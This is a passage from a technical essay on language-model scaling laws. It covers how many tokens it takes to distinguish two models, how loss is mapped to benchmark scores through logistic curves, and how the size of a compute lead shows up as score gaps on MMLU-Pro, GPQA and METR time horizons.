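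Kishino and colleagues estimated their divergences from this variance, using 10,000 excerpts of about 1,000 bytes each, so their results give a measured V. The table assumes four bytes per token.

| Loss gap (nats) | Source of the gap | Gundlach's formula | Spread between copies of one small model | Spread between random models of one type |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.017 | 3× compute, refit | 156 | 2,500 | 24,000 |
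| 0.032 | 10× compute, refit | 83 | 720 | 6,800 |
| 0.046 | 10× compute, Hoffmann's constants | 58 | 350 | 3,300 |

The fourth column uses the 0.1 bits per byte between copies of the 410-million-parameter model. The last column uses 0.95 bits per byte, the median for random pairs of models of the same type, such as two models derived from Llama 2.

The counts rise because random variation can put the worse model ahead. With the gap of 0.032 nats and the smaller spread, the better model is ahead by 2.7 nats on average after 83 tokens, but the standard deviation around that average is 6.8 nats, so the worse model would be ahead about 35% of the time. An observer who followed the original rule and stopped at a factor of 19 would decide after only about 16 tokens and would choose the worse model about 42% of the time.

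The counts in the fourth column may be too high for large models trained on the same text. By the refitted formula, the small Pythia model has about 0.6 nats of reducible loss, six times as much as an optimal 10²⁵ FLOP model, so copies of it can differ more. If the divergence between copies shrinks in proportion to reducible loss, the count for a gap of 0.032 falls from 720 to about 110, not far from Gundlach's 83.

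Rival developers' models are likely to be much further apart. Among the more than 1,000 models in the *Mapping* study, the closest to DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter base model was the same company's 16-billion-parameter mixture of experts, and even those two were 0.19 bits per byte apart. Kishino and colleagues found a median of 2.2 bits per byte for random pairs. At that distance, the token count for a gap of 0.032 would be about 16,000. Their sample includes specialised and fine-tuned models, so two frontier base models are probably closer than the median pair. Gundlach's formula is therefore plausible for two models built with the same recipe, but for rivals its estimate could be too low by a factor of ten or more.

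Anyone who can run both models could measure V directly on the text of interest. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) extends the approximation to answers to prompts, which is closer to how people use the models.

### Large gaps on rare tokens

An average gap of 0.032 nats could mean that the leader gives every correct token a probability about 3% higher. It could also mean that the two models give equal probabilities to 69 out of 70 correct tokens, and that the leader's probability for the remaining one is more than nine times as high. The average is the same in both cases, but the practical consequences may be very different.

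Gundlach and colleagues give the example of arithmetic, where a model must learn the rules to predict what may be a very small set of tokens. Suppose one token in 1,000 is the answer to a sum, and two models predict everything else equally well. The leading model gives the right answer a probability of 0.95, while the trailing model gives it 0.10, as if guessing a digit. The gap on those tokens is ln 9.5, or 2.25 nats, but it adds only about 0.002 nats to the average gap. That is about a tenth of the difference that Kaplan and colleagues expected from changing the random starting point, so the overall loss would barely show that only one of the models can add.

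An observer reading ordinary text would need two such answers to reach odds of 19 to 1, and would have to read about 2,000 tokens to find them. Gundlach's formula gives about 1,200, mainly because it assumes that the test ends at exactly 19 to 1. Here, the first answer brings the odds to 9.5 to 1, and the second raises them to 90 to 1. If every token were such an answer, the observer would need only two tokens.

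The same difference could matter a great deal if someone looked for it. Gundlach and colleagues note that competitors have an incentive to seek out situations their opponents don't know how to handle. A rival that found the trailing model's weakness could give it only sums, and the loss gap would then be 2.25 nats rather than 0.002.

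## From loss to benchmark score

To predict benchmark scores, an analyst needs a second fitted curve that maps loss to score. In two-step prediction, the analyst first predicts a model's loss from its parameter count and number of training tokens, then uses this curve to predict its score.

Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) documented the method in detail in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*. They trained a "ladder" of 16 small models, with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters and 20 to 200 training tokens per parameter. They used the ladder to predict the scores of two larger models in the open OLMo 2 family, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 4 trillion tokens and a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 5 trillion. Training the ladder took less than 1% of the compute used for the two larger models combined.

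### Fitting the curve

The analyst first chooses a loss, such as the loss on general text or the loss on the benchmark's correct answers. To measure the second, the analyst shows the model each question followed by the right answer and averages the loss over the answer alone. Bhagia and colleagues express this answer loss in bits per byte (a bit is 0.69 nats) to reduce the effect of the tokenizer. They also tried a loss that compares the correct answer with the wrong ones, because their tests count the option with the lowest loss as the model's answer. The table shows the errors in their final score forecasts, in percentage points, averaged over eight benchmarks.

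| Loss | Average error, 7B model | Average error, 13B model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General web text (C4) | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| Correct answers only | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| Correct answers compared with wrong ones | 5.1 | 5.3 |

Loss on general text (C4) did best on average, mostly because the other losses did badly on the two ARC sets of school science questions. Loss on correct answers did better on MMLU and HellaSwag, which have by far the most questions. Bhagia and colleagues recommend loss on correct answers as a general rule, because C4 may happen to resemble these benchmarks more than it would resemble others.

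The model's choice depends on both the right and wrong answers, which is a reason to compare them when computing the loss, but the resulting losses fall in a very narrow range. On PIQA, a set of two-option questions about everyday physical tasks, the loss is 0.69 nats for a model that guesses and 0.65 for one that scores 83%. A tiny error in the predicted loss therefore leads to a large error in the predicted score.

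The first step has to predict the same loss that the benchmark curve was fitted to, so a gap in nats per token on general text can't go into a curve fitted to losses on MMLU answers. Bhagia and colleagues fitted the Chinchilla formula separately to each benchmark's loss. Their constants for MMLU imply a compute exponent of about 0.117, compared with 0.178 for general text in the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues. With these exponents, a tenfold compute lead would remove 24% of the reducible loss on MMLU answers and 34% on general text. Some of Bhagia and colleagues' other constants look doubtful, such as a floor of exactly zero for CommonsenseQA, so their 16 small models may be too few to determine the constants well.

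Next, the analyst removes the chance level and sets a ceiling. If c is the chance level and u is the ceiling, the rescaled score is

p = (score − c) / (u − c)

which is 0 for a model that guesses and 1 for the best possible result. If 5% of the official answers were wrong, u would be about 95% instead of 100%. On a four-option test, this hardly affects a score of 50%, for which p is 0.33 with the higher ceiling and 0.36 with the lower one. For a score of 90%, p rises from 0.87 to 0.93, which nearly halves the room left for improvement.

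Bhagia and colleagues fitted both limits to the data, but they added an artificial data point with zero loss and a score of 100% to keep the fit stable. Their fitted ceilings are all 99% or 100%, probably because of that point, so they likely provide little evidence about mislabelled questions.

The usual curve is logistic:

score = c + (u − c) / (1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

L₀ is the loss at which the score is halfway between the limits, and k sets the steepness. Bhagia and colleagues fitted one such curve to each benchmark, using about 1,400 checkpoints (copies of the ladder models saved during training). They averaged neighbouring checkpoints to reduce noise and dropped those from the first 10% of each run.

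The last step is to test the method on larger models left out of the fit. This test is best run twice, once with the large model's true loss, which shows the error of the loss-to-score curve alone, and once with its predicted loss, which shows the error of the whole method.

### Why scores follow an S-shape

A simple argument explains why scores look S-shaped when plotted against the logarithm of compute. Suppose a correct answer consists of T tokens, all of which the model has to get right, and only one answer is acceptable. If the reducible loss on those tokens is R, the model gives each correct token a probability of about e^(−R). Treating the tokens as independent, the probability of getting all of them right is

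accuracy ≈ e^(−T × R)

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo made this argument in 2023, and Fogelson and colleagues extended it to compute. Since reducible loss is a power law, R = A × C^(−γ), the formula becomes

accuracy ≈ exp(−T × A × C^(−γ))

With compute on a logarithmic axis, this is a Gompertz curve, a lopsided S that is steepest at 37% accuracy rather than halfway up, as a logistic curve is. The table uses the refitted Chinchilla constants and assumes that reducible loss is the same on answers as on general text.

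| Compute (FLOP) | Reducible loss | Accuracy, 1 token | Accuracy, 10 tokens | Accuracy, 100 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10²¹ | 0.489 | 61% | 0.8% | under 0.1% |
| 10²³ | 0.215 | 81% | 12% | under 0.1% |
| 10²⁵ | 0.095 | 91% | 39% | under 0.1% |
| 10²⁷ | 0.042 | 96% | 66% | 1.6% |
| 10²⁹ | 0.018 | 98% | 83% | 16% |

The loss falls by the same factor from each row to the next, but accuracy on ten-token answers stays near zero at first, then climbs and levels off. For longer answers, the climb happens at higher compute.

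Accuracy can jump suddenly even while the probabilities of individual tokens improve smoothly. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Schaeffer and colleagues offered this as a possible explanation for "emergent abilities", skills that seem to appear suddenly in larger models.

Bhagia and colleagues observed a jump in accuracy that the formula can't explain. When their two large models had to answer by choosing a letter, accuracy stayed at chance early in training and then rose rapidly, at around 70,000 training steps for the 7B model and 20,000 for the 13B on every benchmark. A letter is a single token, so the length of the answer can't be the cause. The models may simply have learned how to answer in that format. Because no logistic curve fitted the whole pattern and smaller models stayed at chance, they based their main forecasts on ranking the answers.

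Near the top of the curve, the error rate is approximately T × R, so halving it requires halving the reducible loss, which takes 2^(1/γ) times as much compute. That is about 90 times with Hoffmann's exponent of 0.154 and about 50 times with the refit's 0.178. Fogelson and colleagues use the figure of 90. Halving the error rate takes more compute lower on the curve. With the refit's exponent, cutting the error rate on ten-token answers from 61% to 30.5% takes about 200 times as much.

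These multiples also assume that general text and benchmark answers have the same compute exponent. If the exponent for benchmark answers were 0.117, as Bhagia's constants for MMLU suggest, halving a small error rate would take about 370 times the compute. The formula also leaves out that one wrong token often leads to others, that questions differ in difficulty, and that a model can answer correctly even when the right token has a low probability, as long as it is the most likely choice. The argument explains the general shape of the curve, but the numbers still have to come from a fit.

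### Two curves that agree on the data but not beyond it

An analyst can fit the logistic curve to loss or directly to the logarithm of compute. The two versions can look almost identical over the measured range and give very different forecasts for larger models.

Take Bhagia's fitted curve for MMLU, which is

score = 0.26 + 0.74 / (1 + e^(4.83(L − 0.62)))

The fitted floor for the loss is 0.45 bits per byte. Suppose an analyst has measured models between 10²⁰ and 10²³ FLOP, each with the best split between parameters and tokens. The last column of the table shows a logistic curve in log compute. It has the same upper and lower limits as the loss-based curve and is chosen to match it at 10²¹ and 10²³ FLOP. The published constants are rounded, so the scores are only illustrative.

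| Compute (FLOP) | Loss (bits per byte) | Score, logistic in loss | Score, logistic in log compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10²⁰ | 1.13 | 32% | 33% |
| 10²¹ | 0.97 | 38% | 38% |
| 10²² | 0.84 | 45% | 44% |
| 10²³ | 0.75 | 52% | 52% |
| 10²⁵ | 0.62 | 63% | 71% |
| 10²⁷ | 0.55 | 69% | 86% |
| Unlimited | 0.45 | 77% | 100% |

The curves differ by less than two points over the measured range, a gap that ordinary noise could hide, but by 17 points at 10²⁷ FLOP.

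The loss-based curve levels off at 77% because the first step puts a floor of 0.45 on the loss. The curve would approach 100% only at losses below that floor. Adding a data point at zero loss doesn't remove this cap. The compute-based curve can get arbitrarily close to its ceiling because log compute can grow indefinitely. A logistic curve in the logarithm of reducible loss can do the same, but using one requires a good estimate of the floor.

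The formula for T-token answers supports the curves without a cap, since its accuracy approaches 100% as reducible loss approaches zero. Llama 3 405B's MMLU score of 87.3% also makes a limit of 77% implausible, although that model comes from a different family and Meta tested it differently. The cap is therefore probably not a real limit on what models can score. But the ceiling of the compute-based curve is also an assumption, so that curve can easily be too optimistic.

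No single curve is always best, even within the range of ordinary forecasts. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) extrapolated the scores of OLMo-3-7B, another open model, over the course of its training. On ARC-Challenge, the harder of the two ARC sets, an exponential curve in loss had a typical error of 13 points and a logistic curve had one of 7. On ARC-Easy, the exponential curve was almost exact, while the logistic curve was off by 3.6 points.

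### Three forecasts and their errors

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes how Meta forecast Llama 3 405B's score on ARC-Challenge in two steps. Meta first fitted a straight line relating its small models' loss on the correct answers to their training compute, then fitted an S-shaped curve relating loss to accuracy. The small models covered only the high-loss end of that curve, so Meta added its Llama 2 models, although they had a different mixture of training text and a different tokenizer.

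The forecast came close, but a single score can't show whether both steps were accurate or whether their errors happened to cancel.

Bhagia and colleagues report the steps separately. In the table, the first three columns of numbers are relative errors for the 7B model, and the last two are the whole method's errors in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Error in predicted loss | Error in score, given the true loss | Error in score, both steps | Both steps, 7B (points) | Both steps, 13B (points) |
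| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU | 1.3% | 0.3% | 1.3% | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| HellaSwag | 0.3% | 1.1% | 1.4% | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| PIQA | 2.0% | 2.3% | 1.0% | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Social IQa | 4.3% | 4.7% | 2.0% | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 11.7% | 1.0% | 4.2% | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| OpenBookQA | 1.3% | 8.2% | 10.6% | 5.2 | 3.7 |
| ARC-Easy | 13.3% | 4.5% | 9.4% | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 7.0% | 7.6% | 16.9% | 10.4 | 11.1 |

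On four of the eight benchmarks, the method came within about two points for both models. The errors of the two steps partly cancelled on PIQA and Social IQa, where the combined error is smaller than the error of either step, but they added up on ARC-Challenge.

On ARC, the method predicts the difference between two models' scores more accurately than the scores themselves. It underestimated both models by similar amounts, so a forecast of the difference would have been off by only 0.7 points on ARC-Challenge and 2 points on ARC-Easy. That depends on the two models coming from the same family and being trained on the same data. The method's errors may not be similar for models from rival developers.

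An analyst can partly tell in advance which benchmarks will be hard to predict. Bhagia and colleagues measured how much the loss on each benchmark varied over the last ten checkpoints of their largest ladder model. Benchmarks with more variation tended to have larger errors in the loss-to-score step, with a correlation of 0.82 for the 7B model. OpenBookQA, which has only 500 questions, was among those with more variation.

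The prediction error also depends on the size of the ladder. The full ladder used 3.2% of the 7B model's compute and gave an error of 1.3% on MMLU. With only 0.1% of that compute, the error rose to about 12%.

Gadre and colleagues avoided the difficulty of individual benchmarks by predicting an average over 17 of them. They relate the average error rate to the loss on C4 by

Err(L) = ε − k × e^(−λL)

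where ε, k and λ are fitted constants. As the loss falls, the exponential term grows and the error rate drops. Setting ε and k to 1 and λ to T gives Schaeffer's formula for T-token answers, with total loss in place of reducible loss. Like the logistic curve in loss, this curve has a limit at the loss floor, where some errors remain however much compute the developer uses.

"Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks" fitted a relation between loss and average benchmark error to six models. It then used the relation to predict the average error of a 6.9-billion-parameter model that took about 20 times as much compute as all six together. The prediction's relative error was 0.05% for models trained on RedPajama, 0.14% for C4 and 2.9% for RefinedWeb. It was 3.6% for a heavily overtrained model with 1.4 billion parameters, trained on 900 billion tokens.

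The 0.05% error for RedPajama depends heavily on one of the six models in the fit, which had 1.4 billion parameters. Without it, the error rose to 10.6%. Gadre and colleagues conclude that predicting scores takes larger training runs than predicting loss. They also used only the 17 benchmarks on which at least one 154-million-parameter model already scored ten points above chance, which excludes the flat part of the S-curve, where small models' scores are of little use for prediction.

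Individual benchmarks were much harder to predict. For HellaSwag, the relative error in the error rate was 26% with RedPajama and about 80% with the other two datasets. Bhagia's forecasts for HellaSwag were far better, probably because Bhagia used a separate curve for each benchmark and many more data points. An average over many benchmarks is easier to predict because errors in opposite directions cancel, but it doesn't show which skills the leading model is better at.

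### Equal loss means equal performance only on the same data

Reading a score off a loss-to-score curve assumes that models with the same loss perform alike. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, tested when this holds, using over 6,000 checkpoints. They compared models that differed in one feature of their training and measured each model's loss on general text and on the correct answers to nine benchmarks. The two losses followed a power law with two floors:

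L_answers − E_answers ≈ K × (L_text − E_text)^κ

Changing the training data moved the models onto a clearly different curve. Even removing duplicates from one dataset shifted the curve slightly. Changing the tokenizer or the architecture usually made little difference, and model size and training settings made almost none. Mamba models, which process text very differently from transformers, fell on nearly the same curve as transformers trained on the same data.

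Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that models trained on the same data to similar losses will perform about equally well on benchmarks. Lourie and colleagues call this the "perplexity-capability correspondence" (perplexity is e raised to the loss) and rely on it when they use small models to choose between designs for large ones.

But Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured performance as loss on correct answers, not as accuracy. Two models with the same loss on correct answers could differ in accuracy if one gave more probability to the wrong answers. One of their Mamba models never scored above chance on ARC-Challenge, although its loss on correct answers followed the power law. The models they trained themselves also had only about 420 million parameters, so the finding is less certain for frontier models.

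The condition is a serious obstacle to comparing rivals, because developers rarely train on the same data. A curve fitted to one company's models may not apply to another's, even if the analyst knows both losses exactly. The condition also casts some doubt on Meta's use of Llama 2 models to predict Llama 3's score, though the result suggests the shift was small for that benchmark. The method is safest for models of different sizes from one developer, trained on the same mixture of text.

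### Information lost in the average

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* tests whether averaging the loss over tokens hides information that would help forecast benchmark scores. It introduces NeuNeu, a small neural network that forecasts how a model's scores will change during the rest of its training. NeuNeu's inputs are the model's scores from the first 20% of the run and the probabilities the model gave to 256,000 individual tokens.

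Across 66 benchmarks, NeuNeu's average error was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for logistic curves. The logistic curves used the true average loss at the point being predicted, so their errors came entirely from the loss-to-score step. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of token-level information, because NeuNeu also used the model's earlier scores and the logistic curves didn't.

Two other versions of NeuNeu allow a fairer comparison. One received the earlier scores and the average token probability, and the other received only the earlier scores. The table gives their average errors in points.

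| Benchmark | Earlier scores only | With average probability | With individual token probabilities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HellaSwag | 0.92 | 1.79 | 0.51 |
| PIQA | 1.38 | 2.27 | 0.74 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1.57 | 2.20 | 1.41 |
| MMLU | 2.11 | 2.08 | 2.02 |

Individual probabilities improved the forecast on all ten main benchmarks, while the average made it worse on eight. This is good evidence that the average discards useful information, but the benefit of that information varies widely. Using individual probabilities nearly halved the forecast error on HellaSwag but made almost no difference on MMLU.

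The logistic curves had their largest errors on the Pythia models and a hybrid OLMo model, about four times as large as on new runs with familiar data. Those models also differed in architecture and size, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of data, but it shows that a fitted curve can transfer poorly between model families.

NeuNeu also picked the better of two training configurations 76.6% of the time, compared with about 64% for the logistic curves. However, it requires scores from a run already under way and access to the model's token probabilities, so an outsider who knows only the compute ratio between two closed models can't use it.

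## Why the same advantage gives large or small score gaps

An outsider who knows only the compute ratio between two models can use a fitted S-shaped curve to estimate the gap in their scores, but the estimate depends on the trailing model's position on the curve. On the invented benchmark below, a tenfold compute lead produces a gap of 9 points for one pair of models and 50 points for another.

### Position on the curve

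Take a logistic curve in the logarithm of compute. Let x be log₁₀ of compute, and let p again be the rescaled score, from 0 for guessing to 1 for the best possible result:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(x − x₀)))

The midpoint is x₀, and s sets the steepness. The slope at a score of p is s × p × (1 − p). The curve is steepest at the midpoint, where p(1 − p) is 0.25. At a score of 5% or 95%, p(1 − p) is 0.0475, so the curve is less than a fifth as steep as at the midpoint.

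Compute has a simpler effect on the odds, p/(1 − p). The natural logarithm of the odds is called the logit, and for a compute ratio of k

logit(leader) = logit(trailing) + s × log₁₀ k

A given compute ratio therefore adds the same amount to the logit wherever the pair is. Equivalently, it multiplies the odds by the same factor, the odds ratio.

The table uses an invented benchmark where the score rises from 10% to 90% as compute increases 100-fold. The odds rise from 1/9 to 9, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies them by 9, and a threefold increase multiplies them by about 2.9.

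| Trailing model's score | Leader's score, 3× compute | Gap (points) | Leader's score, 10× compute | Gap (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 13% | 8 | 32% | 27 |
| 25% | 49% | 24 | 75% | 50 |
| 50% | 74% | 24 | 90% | 40 |
| 90% | 96% | 6 | 99% | 9 |

The gap is widest when the two models are equally far from the midpoint on opposite sides, as with 25% and 75%.

### How wide real benchmarks are

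A benchmark's width is the number of orders of magnitude of compute between scores of 10% and 90%, and it equals 4.39/s. The invented benchmark has a width of 2, and the real benchmarks researchers have measured are considerably wider.

The best measurement comes from *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* by Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026). They collected scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, for 809 non-reasoning models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They corrected the scores for guessing, converted them to logits and regressed them on log compute, adjusting for developer and release period. A tenfold increase in compute added 0.79 to the logit (standard error 0.19), so the width is about 5.6 orders of magnitude.

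They also split the 122 models from major developers at the median compute and fitted each half separately. The table shows the effect of a tenfold lead under each fit.

| Fit | Logit gain per tenfold compute | Width | 5% becomes | 50% becomes | 90% becomes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invented benchmark | 2.20 | 2.0 | 32% | 90% | 99% |
| MMLU-Pro, major developers, below median compute | 1.10 | 4.0 | 14% | 75% | 96% |
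| MMLU-Pro, all 809 models | 0.79 | 5.6 | 10% | 69% | 95% |
| MMLU-Pro, major developers, above median compute | 0.47 | 9.4 | 8% | 61% | 93% |

With the slope for all models, a threefold lead raises a score from 5% to 7%, from 50% to 59%, or from 90% to 93%. The gap is still largest in the middle, but it never exceeds about 9 points, or about 6 with the slope for the larger models.

The slope for the larger models may be too shallow. Errors in estimated compute flatten a fitted line, and Mertens and colleagues rely on outside estimates for the largest proprietary models. They also put DeepSeek V3 at 10²⁵·⁸ FLOP, about sixteen times Epoch AI's figure for R1, which is built on V3. They appear to have counted all of V3's parameters, not just the active ones.

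Other evidence also points to wide curves. Denain's *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* reports gains of about 12 points per tenfold increase in compute on GPQA Diamond, a selection of GPQA's science questions, and about 17 on the hardest MATH problems. If those gains were the slopes at the midpoints of logistic curves, where the curves are steepest, the widths would be 6.9 and 6.5 orders of magnitude. The curves would be narrower if most of the models were away from the midpoint, and wider if some of the gain came from better methods rather than compute.

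The width doesn't seem to come only from mixing many developers' models. Bhagia's fit used models from a single family, yet a logistic curve drawn through the MMLU scores it gives at 10²¹ and 10²³ FLOP is about eight orders of magnitude wide.

The starting score at a given level of compute also differs between benchmarks. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates the score that only the top 2% of models exceed at each level of pretraining compute, measured after post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into a usable assistant. At 10²⁴ FLOP, this score was 83% on IFEval, a test of following instructions, but 56% on MMLU-Pro and 42% on GPQA.

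Those positions can also change over time. On four of the six benchmarks, curves fitted to one period's models also fit the next period's models well. On MATH, the score attainable with a given amount of compute kept rising, so a curve fitted to older models would underestimate newer models' scores.

### Reporting logits beside points

A gap in points depends heavily on where the scores fall on the scale, so an analyst should report the odds ratio or the logit gap beside it. For example, "69% against 50%, an odds ratio of 2.2" lets a reader compare that lead with one measured near the top of the scale.

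Logits also make it possible to divide a gap among its causes. On MMLU-Pro, after correction for guessing, Llama 2 70B scores 30.2% and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 scores 84.6%, a difference of 54.4 points or 2.5 logits. Mertens and colleagues attribute +2.9 logits to compute, +0.7 to methods shared across the field, +0.3 to the developers' own methods and −1.3 to features of the individual models. These contributions add up to about 2.5 logits, whatever order they are applied in.

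If the score gap were divided in percentage points, each factor's share would depend on the order in which the factors were added. Adding the 0.7 logits for shared methods to Llama 2's score first would raise it from 30% to 47%, a gain of 16 points. Adding them last would raise the score from 73% to 85%, a gain of 11 points. Mertens and colleagues therefore divide the gap in logits.

### When an odds ratio misleads

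An odds ratio calculated from raw scores is wrong on a test that allows guessing. Suppose two models score 30% and 40% on a four-option test. The raw odds ratio is 1.6, but after correcting for the 25% that guessing earns, it is 3.5. Near chance, the corrected ratio is unstable, because a point or two of noise can double the odds. Below chance, the corrected score is negative and has no logit. Epoch AI recorded GPQA Diamond scores of 21% for the 67-billion-parameter DeepSeek LLM and 14% for Mistral 7B, and says models can fall below chance by misunderstanding the question format.

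The same problem arises at the ceiling. For scores of 90% and 93%, the odds ratio is 1.5 if the ceiling is 100%, and 2.6 if errors in the answer key lower it to 95%. At 0.79 logits per tenfold increase in compute, the three-point gap would correspond to a compute ratio of about 3 with the 100% ceiling and about 16 with the 95% ceiling.

The training method may also impose a ceiling below 100%. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits a logistic curve to the share of problems a model solves as reinforcement learning proceeds, and estimates the ceiling from the data instead of assuming 100%. If two developers' methods have different ceilings, no single odds ratio describes the lead at every level of compute.

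When a benchmark mixes easy and hard questions, the odds ratio calculated from two models' total scores understates the ratio on individual questions. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and the trailing model gets 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones, for a total of 50%. If the leader's odds of answering correctly are nine times as high on every question, it gets 98.8% and 50%, for a total of 74.4%. The odds ratio calculated from the totals is 2.9 rather than 9. Mixing difficulties therefore widens the benchmark's curve and may also make it non-logistic. Fogelson and colleagues note that benchmark designers seldom choose the spread of difficulty deliberately, so part of a measured width may be accidental.

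### A gap that opens and then closes

In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach and colleagues track the score gap between two developers' models over time, where one developer has a fixed budget and the other's spending keeps growing. They use their S-shaped curve to convert each model's predicted loss into an MMLU score. The two models score about the same at first. The gap opens as the bigger spender's model climbs the steep part of the curve, and it closes when the other model climbs it later.

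Some tasks require several answers to all be right. If the answers are independent, the chance of getting n of them right is the single-answer score raised to the power n. The gap between two models then persists at higher single-answer scores. On the invented benchmark, a tenfold lead over a model that scores 90% adds 9 points on single questions. With five questions in a row, the trailing model succeeds 59% of the time and the leader 94%, a gap of 35 points. Two models that look almost equal on single questions can therefore perform very differently on work that takes many steps.

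In Gundlach's version, the peak gap shrinks as the number of answers rises. This is partly an artefact of using a curve that levels off at 80%, which limits any model's chance of getting five answers all right to 0.8⁵, or 33%. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that a higher ceiling would change the heights of the peaks.

They compared these predictions with a leaderboard of commercial models run by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Models priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens converged quickly on the best models, as they had separately calculated for users who run models on a fixed budget instead of training their own. The evidence on training supported their predictions less well. When they used parameter counts as a rough substitute for compute, the gap appeared constant or widening. They had expected the gap for 7-billion-parameter models to peak around 2027, but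 the largest MMLU-Pro gap they observed came in 2023–2024.

Gundlach and colleagues call the data inconclusive, which seems right. The early peak in the score gap is only weak evidence against their prediction about loss. A score gap peaks when the two models are on either side of the benchmark's midpoint, and when that happens depends on how hard the questions are. It can happen well before or after the loss gap peaks.

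### Scores with a limit and measures without one

The theorem of Fogelson and colleagues implies that the gap eventually closes for any score, not just MMLU's, that has an upper limit and never falls as compute grows. Both scores climb towards the same limit, even if the leader's effective compute grows faster forever.

On a measure with no upper limit, the outcome depends on how fast the measure grows. The boundary is log log C, the logarithm of the logarithm of effective compute. If the measure becomes negligible relative to log log C as compute grows, the gap closes. If it keeps pace with log log C or outgrows it, the gap lasts. (The proof also requires the growth to be reasonably regular.)

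The boundary comes from taking logarithms twice. Suppose the leader's effective compute multiplies by b every year and the follower's by a. After t years, the logarithms are t × log b and t × log a, plus the same starting constant. Their difference keeps growing, but their ratio settles at log b / log a. Taking the logarithm again turns this constant ratio into a constant difference. With the growth rates that Fogelson and colleagues use, about 11-fold a year for the leader and 3.8-fold for the follower, the leader's advantage on a measure equal to log log C would settle at about 0.6. A measure can easily grow faster than log log C, which rises by only 0.69 when compute is squared.

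The theorem applies to a compute ratio that widens every year. If the ratio stays at three or ten, the condition is stricter, and the gap lasts only if the measure grows at least as fast as log C. When a score follows a logistic curve in log C, its logit grows exactly that fast, so the gap in logits stays constant while the gap in points disappears.

Many scores with an upper limit have a closely related measure without one. For accuracy, one such measure is the number of orders of magnitude by which a model has reduced its error rate. A rise in accuracy from 90% to 98.8% is about 9 points, but it cuts the error rate by a factor of about eight. Another is the time horizon used by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. This is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. A model's time horizon can keep growing after its success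 rate on one-hour tasks has reached 100%.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate that the time horizon grows as compute to the power 0.454. A threefold compute lead multiplies the horizon by about 1.6 and a tenfold lead by about 2.8, whatever the starting point. They tested the power law on only two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and inferred many of the horizons from benchmark scores. It fitted well over about four orders of magnitude of compute, with some levelling off at the top.

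The table applies a tenfold lead to three pairs of models. The success rates on one-hour tasks are based on METR's finding, as Fogelson and colleagues report it, that the tasks a model completes half the time are five times as long as those it completes 80% of the time.

| Trailing model's horizon | Leader's horizon | Gap in horizon | Success on one-hour tasks | Gap (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
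| 4 minutes | 11 minutes | 7 minutes | 9% and 19% | 10 |
| 1 hour | 2.8 hours | 1.8 hours | 50% and 71% | 21 |
| 16 hours | 46 hours | 30 hours | 92% and 96% | 5 |

The compute ratio is the same in the second row and the last, but the gap in success falls by three quarters between them while the gap in hours grows sixteenfold. Together, the two estimates imply that a tenfold compute lead adds 0.90 to the logit of success at a fixed task length, close to the 0.79 for MMLU-Pro.

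Fogelson and colleagues illustrate the choice between such measures with two software engineers. One has to check a coding agent's work every few hours and wants it to be right each time, so once a model is near 100%, a better one adds little. The other wants to hand over the longest task possible and keeps benefiting from better models. An analyst therefore has to decide which of these uses matters before saying whether a lead is shrinking. The theorem also doesn't specify when convergence will happen, and a gap that must eventually close can widen for years first.

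### The same two models on different benchmarks

GPQA Diamond went from difficult to nearly saturated in two years. Epoch AI lists scores of 35% for Anthropic's Claude 2, released in July 2023, and 87% for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025.

Suppose a rival to Grok 4 used the same methods and three times the compute, and that GPQA Diamond has the same slope in logits as MMLU-Pro. The rival would score about 91%, a lead of less than four points. Epoch AI's standard deviations for individual GPQA Diamond scores are mostly between 2 and 4 points, so one test of each model could easily show no difference. On a newer test with the same slope, where Grok 4 scored 50%, the rival would lead by 9 points. If that test were as narrow as the invented benchmark, the lead would be 24 points. Someone could therefore argue that the two models were equal or that the rival was far ahead, depending on which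 test they cited.

Tests that are too hard also hide differences. Llama 2 70B and the much smaller but newer Llama 3.1 8B both scored 25% on GPQA Diamond, exactly chance, so their scores don't show which is better. One safeguard is to choose the benchmarks before seeing the scores and to favour those where both models fall well between chance and the ceiling. Another is to use an index that combines many benchmarks on one scale.

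## Predicting scores from compute without using loss

Developers of closed models publish benchmark scores but rarely losses, and losses measured on different text or with different tokenizers aren't comparable. An analyst can avoid both problems by fitting scores to compute directly. However, the estimated effect of compute then includes the effects of whatever else changes alongside it, such as better data or newer methods.

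### A power law within one training recipe

In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple model the negative logarithm of accuracy as a power law in compute:

−ln Q = A / C^α

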